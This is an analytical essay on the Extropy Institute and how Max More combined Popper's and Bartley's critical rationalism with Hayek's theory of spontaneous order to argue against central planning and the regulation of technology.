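# Popper, Bartley and Hayek in the thought of the Extropy Institute

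## Who were the Extropians, and what did they take from Popper, Bartley and Hayek?

The Extropy Institute was a small Californian organisation that promoted transhumanism, the view that people should use science and technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. Max More, a philosopher from Bristol, England, founded it with the legal scholar Tom Bell and led it through the 1990s. It closed in 2006. Its followers, who called themselves Extropians, took their theory of knowledge from the philosophers Karl Popper and W. W. Bartley and much of their social theory from the economist F. A. Hayek. They drew on all three to argue that no central authority should plan a society or decide which technologies its members may use.

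### The Institute and its people

More grew up as Max O'Connor and chose his new surname as a reminder to keep improving. He read philosophy, politics and economics at St Anne's College, Oxford, and in 1995 completed a doctorate on personal identity at the University of Southern California, according to Closer to Truth's *Max More*. In FUTURES Podcast's *History of Transhumanism w/ Max More & Natasha Vita-More*, he traced his enthusiasm for the future to the moon landings, superhero comics and Robert Heinlein's novels, and said that he worked it out philosophically only later. McClellan (1995) reported in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper the Observer, that More discovered libertarianism in the same years as science fiction and life extension. More saw the removal of limits as a theme common to all three.

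In Los Angeles, More met Bell, who wrote under the name T. O. Morrow. The two started a magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988. The first issue had a print run of 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the movement. The issue covered life extension, machine intelligence, space exploration and alternative social systems. An email list followed in 1991.

The Institute's own founding date is less certain. Natasha Vita-More, its last president, gave 1990 in the closing letter, Extropy Institute's *Next Steps* (2006). More's *Extropy Institute* (1997) describes a tax-exempt educational corporation founded in 1992 as an outgrowth of the magazine, and the sociologist James Hughes also gives 1992 in IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*. *Extropy Institute Closes*, a notice in the libertarian magazine Reason, gives a count of seventeen years, which would put the start in 1989. For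 the legal corporation, 1992 is probably right, because More's statement is the closest in time to the event. An informal group may well have existed from 1990, which would reconcile More's date with Vita-More's, but this is a guess.

The Institute was never large. McClellan counted about 360 paid-up members in 1995 and another 500 people following the email list, and found the head office upstairs in More's apartment in Marina del Rey. Most of the arguing took place on the list. The Institute also ran five conferences between 1994 and 2001, and their programmes survive in its *Conferences & Summits*. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote at the first, EXTRO 1, held in Sunnyvale, California, in 1994. More spoke there on Bartley's theory of rationality, Bell spoke on why anyone should respect the law, and a panel discussed how the Extropians might keep their own ideas from hardening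 into dogma.

*Extropy Institute closing doors* (2006), a post on History News Network's blog pages, reported the closure on 9 May. The board had voted for it unanimously because it considered the Institute's mission essentially complete. In her letter, Vita-More directed members to the Proactionary Principle, More's rule for technology policy, which protects the freedom to innovate. More framed it in opposition to the precautionary principle, which advises holding back a new technology while its harms remain uncertain. If a modified crop might damage wild plants, for example, a precautionary regulator waits for evidence of safety, while a proactionary one also considers what would be lost by waiting.

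### What "extropy" and "transhumanism" meant

"Extropy" is a made-up opposite of "entropy", the physics term for disorder. Vita-More credited Bell with coining it in 1988, but the notice in Reason credits More. Its official definition appeared in *The Extropian Principles*, the Institute's statement of shared values, which More wrote and revised in numbered versions. In version 2.6, More (1996) defined extropy as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth. In version 3.0, More (1998) shortened the list, added "order" and "capacity for improvement", and referred to the "extent" of these things in a system.

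Neither version has a unit or a way to add up such different qualities, so extropy was never a quantity in the sense that entropy is. In a later edition of the Extropy Institute's Principles, More explained that the word does not refer to a real entity or force and is only a metaphor for whatever contributes to human flourishing.

Extropian thought was a form of transhumanism. The biologist Julian Huxley had used the word in 1957, and More presented the idea as an extension of humanism. Humanists favour reason, progress and values based on human well-being instead of religious authority. Transhumanists accept all that and add that human nature itself can be improved, so they see no reason for technology to stop at bringing people up to the human norm, as spectacles do for weak eyes. More expected the important technologies to include genetic engineering, artificial intelligence, links between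 brains and computers, and molecular nanotechnology, the building of materials and machines atom by atom.

This programme had a political side from early on. People who intend to experiment on their own bodies soon face safety regulators, and in version 2.6 More promised to resist anyone who used state power to impose their opinions about safety. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997), an information sheet, listed "centralized, coercive governance" alongside death among the supposed inevitabilities that Extropians were bold enough to challenge.

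### Popper, Bartley and Hayek

Karl Popper (1902–94) came from Vienna. According to a profile from the Hoover Institution, the Californian research centre that holds his papers, as a young man there he compared Einstein's physics with the theories of Marx, Freud and Alfred Adler. Followers of those three seemed able to explain whatever happened. Einstein's general theory of relativity, by contrast, implied that starlight passing near the sun would bend slightly, so astronomers could have refuted it by finding no bending. Popper concluded that a scientific theory is one that observation could show to be false, and that even a theory that survives its tests stays tentative.

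This rests on fallibilism, the view that any belief may turn out to be false. A commuter whose bus has come at eight every morning for a year can still be wrong about tomorrow. Popper rejected justificationism, the view that a belief is rational only if something establishes it. A justificationist who wants to know whether the milk is fresh looks for a guarantee, perhaps the date on the carton, and then has to ask what guarantees the date. Popper's own view, critical rationalism, is that knowledge grows by proposing ideas and trying to refute them, not by proving them. Someone acting in this spirit supposes that the milk is fresh, sniffs it, and pours it away if it smells sour.

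Popper carried the same attitude into politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), an attack on Plato, Hegel and Marx that he called his war effort. By an open society, Popper meant one whose institutions people can criticise and change without violence, as voters do when they remove a government. Its method of reform is piecemeal social engineering, which means changing institutions one at a time and correcting the errors that appear. For example, a town council might make one street one-way, watch the traffic for six months and reverse the change if the jams get worse.

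W. W. Bartley (1934–90) was an American who trained for the Protestant ministry, lost his faith, and went to the London School of Economics to study under Popper. He took his doctorate there in 1962 and published *The Retreat to Commitment* the same year. The book extends Popper's view into what Bartley's followers, including More, call pancritical rationalism. Under this view, every position is held open to criticism, including pancritical rationalism itself, and none needs justification.

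The extension was also a criticism of Popper, who had written that rationalism ultimately rests on a kind of faith in reason. Bartley thought this concession damaging and unnecessary. Agassi (2012), in *Critical Rationalism, Comprehensive or Qualified*, calls Bartley a dissenting disciple and describes the ill feeling that followed when he labelled Popper a fideist, someone who rests reason on faith. The two men fell out at a London conference in 1965 and made peace only in 1974. The Hoover profile somewhat understates this conflict when it describes Bartley as Popper's collaborator for 30 years.

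F. A. Hayek (1899–1992), also from Vienna, won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1974. His central idea was spontaneous order, which arises from many agents following rules, without anyone designing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* discusses the standard example, language. Nobody invented English grammar or runs it, yet millions of speakers follow its rules and adjust them as they go. A constructed order, by contrast, is one that somebody designed for a purpose, such as a machine, a railway timetable or the legal structure of a firm.

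Hayek thought that undesigned orders could use knowledge that no designer could collect. Much of what a society runs on is dispersed knowledge, which concerns local circumstances and is spread over many people, so that no single mind or office holds it all. One shopkeeper knows which customers pay late, and a driver across town knows which road floods. Some of it is also tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words, as when cyclists stay upright though most could not explain how.

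The three men's careers crossed repeatedly. Popper met Hayek in England in 1935 or 1936, and after the war Hayek arranged the post at the London School of Economics that brought Popper back from New Zealand. They corresponded for the rest of their lives. According to the Hoover Institution, Popper wrote *The Open Society* before he had seen *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek's wartime attack on planning, so they reached their common ground separately. An Extropian who cited them together was citing two critics of utopian planning, but only Hayek championed the free market. Popper began as a socialist and moved to the right over his life, but as late as 1974 he still believed that the state should take a controlling interest in public companies.

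Bartley linked Popper and Hayek more closely. He became the first general editor of Hayek's collected works and edited the opening volume, *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), in which Hayek used Bartley's account of justificationism to argue against the belief that reason can redesign society. How much of the book Hayek wrote is disputed. The historian of economics Bruce Caldwell has suggested that Bartley may have written the published text, and if so the book is weak evidence that Hayek came to Bartley's philosophy on his own. Bartley was writing biographies of both Hayek and Popper when he died in 1990. *The Fatal Conceit* had thus combined Popper's theory of knowledge, in Bartley's version, with Hayek's theory of society in the year *Extropy* began, and More would offer the Extropians the same combination.

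### The evidence of the reading lists

Max More ended the Extropian Principles with a list of recommended books, which looks like an easy way to check the three thinkers' influence. The list in version 3.0 (1998) includes Bartley's *The Retreat to Commitment* under philosophy and thinking, and Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* and Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* under economics and society.

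The reading list in version 2.6 does not include Popper, Bartley or Hayek. The copy that More posted to the email list in July 1996 is not entirely reliable evidence for this, because the archive has dropped lines from it and several sentences break off in the middle. But a second copy, which Robert Munafo keeps on his website beside More's version 3.0, has a reading list with no visible gaps, and the three are missing there too. The political books in both copies are Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues for a market society without a state, Jan Narveson's *The Libertarian Idea*, and W. Duncan Reekie's *Markets, Entrepreneurs and Liberty*.

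The reading lists lagged behind the ideas, so they don't show that More discovered the three between 1996 and 1998. Version 2.6 already has "Spontaneous Order" as one of its five principles. It also includes the claim that market prices carry more information than any person or organisation could gather, which is Hayek's argument whether or not he is named. McClellan had named Rand and Hayek as Extropian influences in 1995, and Hughes traces the principle of spontaneous order to the same pair. In both versions, the list came with a disclaimer that including a book did not imply full agreement with it.

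The reading lists are more useful as a guide to what More emphasized. In both July 1996 and 1998, he recommended the same ten books to readers with time for only ten. These include work by Rand and Friedman but nothing by Popper, Bartley or Hayek. The Extropians' hostility to government therefore had other sources, and a reader could come to it through Rand or Friedman without Popper's theory of knowledge. The full list includes Popper's political book but not *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, so Bartley is the only one who represents the theory of knowledge there. In the body of the text, Popper's terms "critical rationalism" and "piecemeal" social engineering appear in version 3.0, from 1998, but not in 2.6. Both are in the section on the "Open Society", the principle that replaced "Spontaneous Order".

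More's 1994 talk at EXTRO 1, "Pancritical Rationalism: An Extropic Metacontext for Memetic Progress", is earlier and firmer evidence of Bartley's influence than any book list. In the notes to version 3.0, More still referred readers to the talk for an account of what the Extropians meant by rational thinking.

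## How does pancritical rationalism work, and why did Max More adopt it?

Pancritical rationalism is an answer to an old problem about justifying beliefs. Suppose a patient believes a drug is safe because a trial found no serious side effects. A sceptical friend asks why the patient trusts the trial. The patient says the researchers used sound statistics, and the friend asks what makes the statistics sound. The chain of reasons must then go on for ever, stop at something the patient accepts for no reason, or go round in a circle, so that the patient trusts the statistics because they have worked well in trials.

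This is awkward for anyone who thinks that rational people believe only what they can justify. Stopping without a reason looks like faith, so a religious believer can answer the rationalist with "you too have a faith", a reply known as the *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too"). Cíntora (2004), in *Miller's Defence of Bartley's Pancritical Rationalism*, quotes Bartley's version of the argument: logic limits reason so severely that everyone must commit themselves to something irrationally, so the believer may choose any commitment, and nobody has the right to criticise the believer for it.

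### Popper's answer and Bartley's

Popper faced the problem in *The Open Society*. He considered the rule that one should discard any assumption that neither argument nor experience can support, and noticed that the rule itself would have to be discarded, because neither can support it. An argument for listening to arguments persuades only people who already listen to them. Popper concluded that a rationalist has to adopt the rational attitude first, and he called this "an irrational faith in reason". He considered it a moral decision rather than an arbitrary one, and defended it by arguing that people who scorn reason end up appealing to violence to settle their disputes. But he held that consequences could only inform the decision, and that each person still had to judge them by conscience.

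Bartley thought that if Popper started from an irrational commitment, he could hardly object when a believer started from a different one. Popper saw some force in this objection. Taliga (2026) reports in *On comprehensively critical rationalism, relativism, and fake criticism* that discussions with Bartley led Popper to replace "irrational decision" in one passage with a milder phrase about a tentative act of faith. The phrase "irrational faith in reason" stayed in the book.

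Bartley's solution was to separate criticism from justification. Critics traditionally ask what supports a belief and reject it if nothing does. But they can also look for something wrong with the belief, such as a contradiction, a false prediction or a failure to solve the problem at hand. For Bartley, a person may rationally hold a position without justifying it, as long as they keep it open to criticism and it survives severe examination. A patient, for example, may go on believing that a drug is safe while serious attempts to find harm keep failing, but should give up the belief if one succeeds.

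The rule also has to apply to itself. Popper had seen that "Justify everything" fails this test, but "Hold everything open to criticism" can pass it, because people can hold that rule open to criticism too. The rationalist then needs no founding act of faith, and the believer's reply of "you too" no longer applies. Agassi, who sides with neither man overall, thinks Bartley proved this conclusively. Popper had lowered the standard of rationality from proof to criticism and had also conceded a faith in reason, and Bartley showed that the lower standard made this faith unnecessary.

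On this view, rationality belongs to people rather than statements. Two people can believe the same thing, one rationally and the other dogmatically, depending on how they treat objections. No one has to doubt everything at once. Every criticism relies on assumptions that the critic is not questioning at the moment but can question later.

### A worked example: the law of non-contradiction

The Extropians' FAQ had an entry on pancritical rationalism. Daniel Ust, a member of the email list who posted as Technotranscendence, copied it into his *Comments on the FAQ* (1999). The entry uses the example of the law of non-contradiction, the rule that a statement and its denial cannot both be true. Any proof offered to justify the law would already rely on it.

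The entry instead puts the law forward as a conjecture and asks what would happen to critical argument without it. Suppose a detective shows that a suspect who claims to have been in Leeds was not there. If the claim and its denial could both be true, the suspect could accept the evidence and keep the alibi. The entry says that argument can do without some other laws of logic but not this one, and that every alternative does worse. It concludes that people should accept the law for now and use it to test more complicated ideas for consistency, which it calls "an epistemic bootstrapping scheme".

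If nobody can criticise anything without the law in this example, it is hard to see how anybody could criticise the law itself. Cíntora (2024) argues in *Pancritical Rationalism Re Examined* that the basic logic needed for criticism is open to criticism in name only, because no criticism of it could succeed.

The philosopher David Miller, a defender of Popper, had already answered worries of this kind in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction* (2007). He points out that an argument that assumes its own conclusion proves nothing, but a critic may assume a rule in order to refute it. For example, a critic can test the absurd rule that any statement follows from any other by starting with a true statement and using the rule to infer that the statement is false. The rule has then led from truth to falsehood, which discredits it even though the critic relied on it.

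This works well against bad rules. It is harder to apply to the law of non-contradiction, because a clash between two results counts as a refutation only for someone who already rejects contradictions. Miller admits that his examples show only that if a rule is valid, then it is invalid, and he left it to later work to show that the rule is simply invalid. It is therefore an open question whether anyone could successfully criticise the most basic law of logic.

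### More's essay of 1994

More brought Bartley's theory, pancritical rationalism, to the Extropians in his talk at EXTRO 1, which offered it as an "extropic metacontext for memetic progress". "Metacontext" is Bartley's word for the intellectual setting in which people hold their beliefs. *popper and bartley and the philosophy of classical liberalism* (2010), a blog post by an admirer of both men, compares it to a seed-bed in which some plants thrive and others are stunted. A "meme" is an idea regarded as something that copies itself from mind to mind. More was therefore proposing pancritical rationalism as a setting in which better ideas could develop.

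Max More adopted pancritical rationalism mainly because of the example of Ayn Rand's followers. *Dynamic Faith in Pancritical Rationalism* (Cannon, 2011) quotes his explanation. Rand's philosophy, Objectivism, officially opposed blind faith, dogma and unquestioned authority, and its slogan was "check your premises". Yet More thought that many Objectivists had become true believers suffering from "a hardening of the orthodoxies". In Cannon's summary, More blamed their sense that the system was complete: they had treated some assumptions as final and never gone back to them.

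The warning applied to More's own audience because the Extropians also praised independence and reason, and *Atlas Shrugged* was among the ten books he recommended first. Praising independent thought had not protected Rand's admirers from dogmatism, so More wanted a rule that opened the movement's principles to attack. He returned to the point in *New Enlightenment*, a Telepolis interview in which he linked pancritical rationalism to Nietzsche. Nietzsche had foreseen that later generations might make him a guru, and he had his prophet Zarathustra ask followers why they did not pluck at his wreath.

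More also wanted to answer the believer's "you too" argument, which holds that rationalists also start from something unproven. If everyone must do so, he asked, why not adopt the Pope's proclamations, one's feelings, the will of the people or the assertions of the Führer? Bartley's theory let him reply that none of these can serve as a standard beyond criticism, and neither can the senses, the intellect or the opinion of scientists. This position did not require endless doubt. More granted that someone might have implanted all our memories a few moments ago, and thought we should not rule this out in principle but need not take it seriously.

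Criticizing an idea requires tests, and More offered several: whether it fits the evidence of the senses, whether it is consistent with itself and whether it is simple. The FAQ's longer list adds whether the idea solves the problem it was meant to solve, how much it explains, how well it fits with other scientific theories and whether it is elegant. According to the FAQ, people should also judge these tests against rival tests.

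More made the link to memes in a passage that J. R. Molloy, another member of the list, quoted to Ust in 2001 and that survives in Ust's reply, *Re* (2001). He promised that a culture that welcomes criticism would hasten the death of "poorly-supported views and ineffective practices" and immunise people against dogma. "Poorly-supported" is an odd term for a follower of Bartley, who did not think views needed support.

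The promise is also a factual claim, and there are reasons to doubt it. Agassi points out that the medieval scholastics criticised one another constantly but made little progress, because they argued inside a framework that they exempted from criticism. He and Paul Feyerabend also argued that suspending criticism for a while is sometimes wise. More's rule forbids such an exemption, but it does not establish that the ideas that survive criticism will also be the ones that spread.

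### "Rational Thinking" in the Principles

The theory became more visible in the Extropian Principles in 1998. Version 2.6 had no separate principle about reason, and its remarks on critical inquiry and blind faith were under "Self-Transformation". In version 3.0, More moved them into a new seventh principle, "Rational Thinking", and added a paragraph that is close to Bartley. He wrote that Extropians accept "no final intellectual authorities". In his view, no person, institution, book or single principle can be the standard of truth, all beliefs are fallible, and people should keep re-examining their own intellectual standards. Bartley's theory differs from ordinary open-mindedness because it also requires people to apply criticism to those standards.

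More also made a smaller change in the same direction. In version 2.6, he described the Extropian philosophy as "firmly founded in science, reason, and the boundless search for improvement". In version 3.0, he described it as "open to revision according to" the same three things. This removed a claim to firm foundations, which a follower of Bartley should not make. However, the new principle still expresses confidence that science can discover "the world as it really is", a much bolder claim than the sentence about fallibility.

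### Is it circular?

The Extropians argued about pancritical rationalism on their email list for years. *Re* (1995), a post on another list, called it "a favorite extropian topic of debate".

In February 1997 Gregor Houston objected that pancritical rationalism had made a god of reason. He thought it was circular because people can criticise reason only by reasoning. More replied in *Re* (1997) that it was "a spiral of argumentation". He argued that reason is a procedure people can apply to itself and improve, as Houston was doing in his message. More accepted that ideas can come from anywhere, including drink or a hot tub, as long as reason tests them afterwards.

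Miller's distinction supplies the argument that the image of a spiral lacks. Using reasoning to defend reason would be circular, but using it to attack reason is not, since a successful attack would reveal a fault. Miller accepts that surviving such attacks gives reason no guarantee. Max More largely accepted this too. He told Houston that he knew he was alive and male, but only with "contextual certainty", not absolute certainty.

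Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist with a Mormon upbringing, raised a related objection in 2011. In his essay, More had admitted that someone might one day find a standard that critics must use and cannot criticise, though he doubted it. Cannon proposed trust in meaning as such a standard, arguing that nobody can criticise anything without trusting that words and thoughts mean something and that other people can share that meaning.

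Much of this disagreement is about the word "faith". More used it for fixed belief held without evidence or against it, while Cannon means trust that stays open to question, which More had no reason to reject. The remaining issue resembles the problem about logic, because a critic who denied all meaning would need meaningful words to do it. Critics therefore can't avoid trusting in meaning, but that doesn't make their trust a dogma in Bartley's sense, because they can still examine any argument against it.

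### Post's paradox

The philosopher John Post found a more technical difficulty, and Bartley restated it himself. Take two statements:

- A: All positions are open to criticism.
- B: A is open to criticism.

Let A be the claim that everything is open to criticism, and B the claim that A is open to criticism. B follows from A, so a critic who shows that B is false also shows that A is false. But showing that A is false is a way of criticising A, which makes B true. Any successful refutation of B therefore proves B. It seems that nobody can criticise B, in which case something is beyond criticism and A is false.

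Bartley found nothing wrong with the argument. He suggested that it might be handled with the techniques logicians use for self-referential statements, such as sorting statements into levels, but Cíntora considers this too vague to count as a solution. Miller answered that only the positions people adopt need to be open to criticism, not every statement that follows from them. A testable scientific theory has untestable consequences, and nobody counts that against it. Likewise, A is a position, and B merely follows from it. In his 2004 paper, Cíntora replied that Miller had no general way to tell positions from mere statements, and that a believer could now claim the same exemption for a few core beliefs.

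Miloš Taliga proposed a better solution in 2022. The paradox arises only if "open to criticism" means "can be shown to be false". That reading was never sensible, since no true statement would then be open to criticism. If the phrase means only that people can argue against a statement, perhaps without success, the paradox disappears. Cíntora conceded this in 2024, but asked whether such a mild requirement excludes anyone.

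### Do the senses return as a foundation?

Ust argued in 1999 that pancritical rationalists reject foundations and then reintroduce them without acknowledging it. One of the FAQ's main tests is whether an idea contradicts reproducible sensory data. Ust argued that if sense perception can overturn an idea, perception is acting as a foundation. He also asked why anyone should prefer Ockham's razor, the rule of choosing the simpler theory, to reading tea leaves. The natural answer is that the razor gives better results, but people use their senses to judge results, so they already trust their senses before the criticism starts.

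In July 2001, Ust wrote in *Re* (2001) that no one on the list had taken up his challenge in more than two years. The fullest reply came from Chris Hibbert, who had commented on drafts of version 3.0. In *Re* (2002), he described pancritical rationalism as a toolkit that includes perception, consistency and simplicity. People evaluate each tool with the help of the others, so none of them is the single foundation. Miller similarly argues that scientists rely on observation reports because they are easy to check and replace, not because they are certain.

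This answers half of the objection. People can use their eyes to test an idea without treating them as infallible, just as a cook can use a thermometer and still check it in boiling water. But Ust also wanted to know why this toolkit is better than another whose tools support one another equally well, such as tea leaves checked against dreams. Hibbert said that some tools "work well", which assumes a standard for success.

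*Why advocate pancritical rationalism?* (2009) argues that critical rationalists can accept that some procedures track the truth, even if nobody can justify that belief from the inside, and that they should then try to find out which ones do. This is plausible, but it gives Ust part of what he wanted by readmitting a kind of justification.

### Who decides which criticism is valid?

Dan Fabulich, another commenter on the drafts, had complained in *Re* (1997) that the theory left plenty of room for any religion with a consistent idea of spirituality. In *Re* (2000), he turned this into the most damaging objection on the list. He imagined a cardinal in Galileo's time who says he knows the Earth does not move because this view has withstood all valid criticism. The cardinal considers any criticism that ignores Scripture invalid, so he can dismiss the astronomers' arguments. He is using agreement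 with Scripture as a test, which More did not include among his own tests.

Fabulich anticipated two replies. The first is that the cardinal eventually lost the argument. Fabulich answered that if losing a popularity contest refutes a view, then cryonics and Extropianism, both fringe ideas, were refuted too. The second is that the cardinal never opened Scripture to criticism. Fabulich answered with a communist who asks why the rationalist has not opened logic to criticism, and who adds that experts now control the standards of truth.

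Cíntora made a similar objection to Taliga in 2024, using a modern creationist instead of the cardinal. Taliga had proposed that a view is open to criticism if people can work out its consequences and compare them with the values they prefer. The creationist does that, and his chief value is agreement with a literal reading of Genesis. Taliga replied in 2026 that this is "fake criticism", because someone who rescues a favourite belief from every objection with a new excuse is not trying to find out whether it is wrong. Real criticism, he argued, requires values such as objective truth, charity towards opponents and a willingness to admit error.

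That answers the evasive cardinal, but not a sincere one who has examined his standards and still ranks Scripture first. Taliga can say that the cardinal's values are worse and point to their consequences, but he admits that he cannot justify his own. The main point of Fabulich's objection is still unanswered, because openness to criticism cannot by itself settle what counts as good criticism.

The need for values is a reason to return to Popper's moral decision to take other people's arguments seriously, which Bartley had tried to do without. Antoni Diller (2015), in *Pancritical rationalism*, argues that this was Bartley's mistake. Popper had already written in 1945 that people can in principle criticise any assumption, so his theory already contained Bartley's supposed improvement. Diller considers the moral nature of the decision one of the best things in Popper's theory, because it gives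 rationality an ethical side that rival theories leave out. He says that living by the decision is an almost daily struggle. Bartley, by contrast, saw nothing wrong with adopting pancritical rationalism by tossing yarrow stalks, an old Chinese method of divination. Diller adds that Bartley kept some of the justificationism he attacked, because he thought that people should abandon a position when the argument for it turns out to be invalid, even though a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

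Diller is persuasive about what Bartley left out, but less persuasive about Popper's consistency. Popper wrote of an irrational faith in reason, and Agassi is right that a theory based on criticism did not need one. Miller thinks readers have made too much of an unfortunate phrase. But the moral decision does not depend on the phrase, and More's reply to Houston leaves room for it, because he presented truth as a goal for people who already value accuracy, honesty and progress. Neither Bartley nor More had an argument that would persuade someone who did not share those values.

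## How did Hayek's spontaneous order become an argument against regulating technology?

Pancritical rationalism concerns how people should test their ideas. The Extropians took from Hayek an account of how a society uses knowledge that no single person has. In a 1991 essay, More combined this account with examples from biology and computing and concluded that governments should stop regulating drugs, research and genetic self-modification.

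### The tin shortage

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no planner ever knows every resource, every technique and everyone's preferences, because the relevant facts exist only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces in the minds of separate people. For a planner who did know all this, finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic.

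Many of these facts are ordinary. Hayek mentions a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty cargo steamers, and an estate agent who knows which opportunities are open at the moment. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly, and official statistics leave it out because statisticians have to group together things that differ in place and quality. A ministry may know how many lorries stand idle across the country but not that one is parked beside a farm with ripening plums.

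Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions. They also need to know something about the rest of the economy, which they learn from prices. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. Tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A canning firm then uses less tin or switches to another material, which raises demand for that material, and its other users adjust in turn. The canner does not need to know why tin became scarcer. Tens of thousands of people economise on tin without an order from anyone, even though only a handful may know the cause.

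Hayek claimed only that people "move in the right direction", not that the result is perfect. He opposed central planning, which he defined as "direction of the whole economic system according to one unified plan", but he did not oppose planning as such, since everyone who runs a business or a household plans. He saw competition as planning by many separate people.

### Would faster computers rescue the planner?

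Knowledge can be dispersed without being tacit. A warehouse manager knows how many boxes are on the shelves and could telephone the number to planners in the capital. A baker who can feel when dough is ready has tacit knowledge, which she could not pass on by telephone. *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?*, a note by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, separates both points from the computational one that even planners who had gathered all the knowledge could not work out a plan from it.

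More (1991), in *Order Without Orderers*, used all three arguments and added some practical ones. People may not want to give a planner their information. Officials keep revising their figures for output and employment, and the economy has changed by the time the figures arrive. Entrepreneurs often cannot describe how they work with customers and colleagues. More held that even if planners overcame these obstacles, they would still fail, however powerful their computers, because they could not coordinate so much information. The market avoids the problem because a producer's skill affects the prices she can offer without her having to explain it to anyone.

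More asserted the point about computing power without demonstrating it. Tacit knowledge gives a better reason to doubt that computers would help, since a machine cannot process what nobody has entered. But in the same essay More was enthusiastic about artificial neural networks, which learn to recognise patterns from examples and feedback without being given the rule. A planner with such a network and many recordings of bakers at work might capture some of what the bakers cannot say. The planner would still need the bakers' cooperation, and would need the information before it was out of date.

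### "Order Without Orderers"

The essay appeared in the seventh issue of *Extropy*. It now circulates as a blog reprint, but some of its wording seems to have changed, so it is a better guide to More's arguments than to his exact words.

Max More applied Hayek's contrast between spontaneous and constructed orders well beyond society. He counted crystals and living things as spontaneous orders, and paintings and computer programs as constructed ones. Many cases are a mix of the two. What a person does in a month depends partly on plans and partly on chance meetings, and a corporation has a designed charter but many working habits nobody designed.

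More gave three reasons why people overlook spontaneous orders. First, these orders can be more complex than anything a designer could understand and build, so people who look at a market may see only chaos. Second, they are abstract. English consists of relations between speakers, not of particular people, so it remains English after all its present speakers have died. Observers therefore need a theory before they can recognise the order. Third, spontaneous orders have no purpose of their own. Millions of people pursue their own purposes in a market, but the market itself is not for anything in the way that a car is for driving.

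As More explained, order can arise without a designer when the parts of a system follow the right kind of rules. In evolution, these are the rules of physics and genetics. In the Game of Life, a computer simulation, each cell in a grid turns on or off according to the state of its neighbours, and moving shapes appear that are not specified in the rules. More also described a tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which computer strategies repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. A simple strategy called Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, came to dominate, though nobody had programmed that outcome.

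More saw a parallel here between religious believers, who think that life needs a creator, and socialists, who think that an economy needs a planner. He thought both groups held these views because they underestimated what rules can produce. He suggested that this might explain why so many Extropians were both atheists and supporters of free markets. He told the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that research on complexity pointed towards "a system without people in the middle".

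The examples show less than this. In each, a set of rules produces a result that nobody planned, and that result may be good or bad. Evolution produced tapeworms as well as eyes, and the shapes in the Game of Life are of no use to anyone. In the computing examples, people also directed the process, or at least set it up. Programmers wrote the rules, Axelrod set the scoring, and the trainer of a neural network decides which outputs count as successes. Max More allowed that someone may create the conditions for a spontaneous order. But if people can design the rules and leave the outcome open, a legislature might do so too.

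More wanted markets to be governed by private property rights, beginning with each person's ownership of themselves. Thieves and fraudsters would mainly owe restitution to their victims. Polluters would pay because someone would own what they polluted, and More told the Observer in 1995 that the oceans and the air should become private property for this reason. He thought these rights had to be carefully defined and respected in both law and culture.

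More left open whether protecting property requires a state. Bell went further in the same issue, with an article on privately produced law. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2002) dates the magazine's clear commitment to radical libertarianism to these two pieces. This is fair, although Hughes also describes the principle of "Spontaneous Order" as a belief in an anarchistic market. The principle's short wording in the early 1990s was milder. It was a call to support "decentralized, voluntaristic social coordination processes", which many people who accept a state could agree to.

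### The demands of 1991

More moved from theory to policy in the second half of the essay. He proposed abolishing the Food and Drug Administration, the American agency that must approve a medicine before a company may sell it. He wanted to lift the rules on research, genetic self-modification and drugs that enhance the mind, and he suggested that Extropians with legal training work towards a constitutional right to modify oneself. He also argued that email deserved at least the legal protection of paper mail, because a state that could read private discussions would hold back progress.

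More's example of the opposite approach was H. G. Wells, who had imagined a world run centrally by scientific experts. More replied that governments had failed for decades at planning industry and investment, and would do no better at planning the development of human beings. He proposed instead that people be free to experiment on themselves, with the one restriction that they not interfere with anyone else's chosen path. Different people trying different paths would make discoveries that a single plan would miss, and trade and communication would spread the results.

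He applied the same reasoning to reproduction and space. He argued that parents, not governments, should decide their children's genetic make-up, but should also bear the social costs of having them. He suggested starting by removing the education subsidies and welfare benefits that, in his view, encouraged large families. He thought space settlements would let groups with different politics, religions or even bodies try out their own ways of living.

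### Markets for computing, ideas and money

Some Extropians tried to build new spontaneous orders as well as defend existing ones. Mark Miller and Eric Drexler's *Markets and Computation* (1988) proposed markets inside computer systems. Max More explained that in such a market, each program would have exclusive control of its own data, much as an owner controls property, and programs would bid against one another for memory and disk space, with higher prices at busy times. No central program would have to know what every other program needs. According to Reason's *How 1990s Libertarians Laid the Groundwork for Cryptocurrency*, Miller and Drexler had studied Hayek on the advice of their friend Phil Salin, and in 1990 an economics journal called the three "high-tech Hayekians".

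Robin Hanson wanted to use prices to settle scientific controversies. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), he complained that universities tend to reward researchers for being popular instead of right. His *Idea Futures*, published in *Extropy*, described the remedy. A bank sells a pair of coupons for $1. One pays $1 if a person lands on Mars by a certain date, and the other pays $1 if nobody does. The bank takes no risk, because exactly one coupon will pay. If traders value the first coupon at 23 cents, the price implies that the chance of a landing is about 23 per cent. Anyone who knows better can profit by trading, which moves the price to reflect what they know.

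In Hanson's fictional example, a physics student opens a betting market on an idea that his professors have dismissed. His university bets against him and pushes the odds down to 2 per cent. The extra money attracts speculators, who pay other students to check the calculations. Experiments eventually confirm the idea, and he makes $700,000 on a stake of $20,000. The story implies that a rich trader can distort such a price for years.

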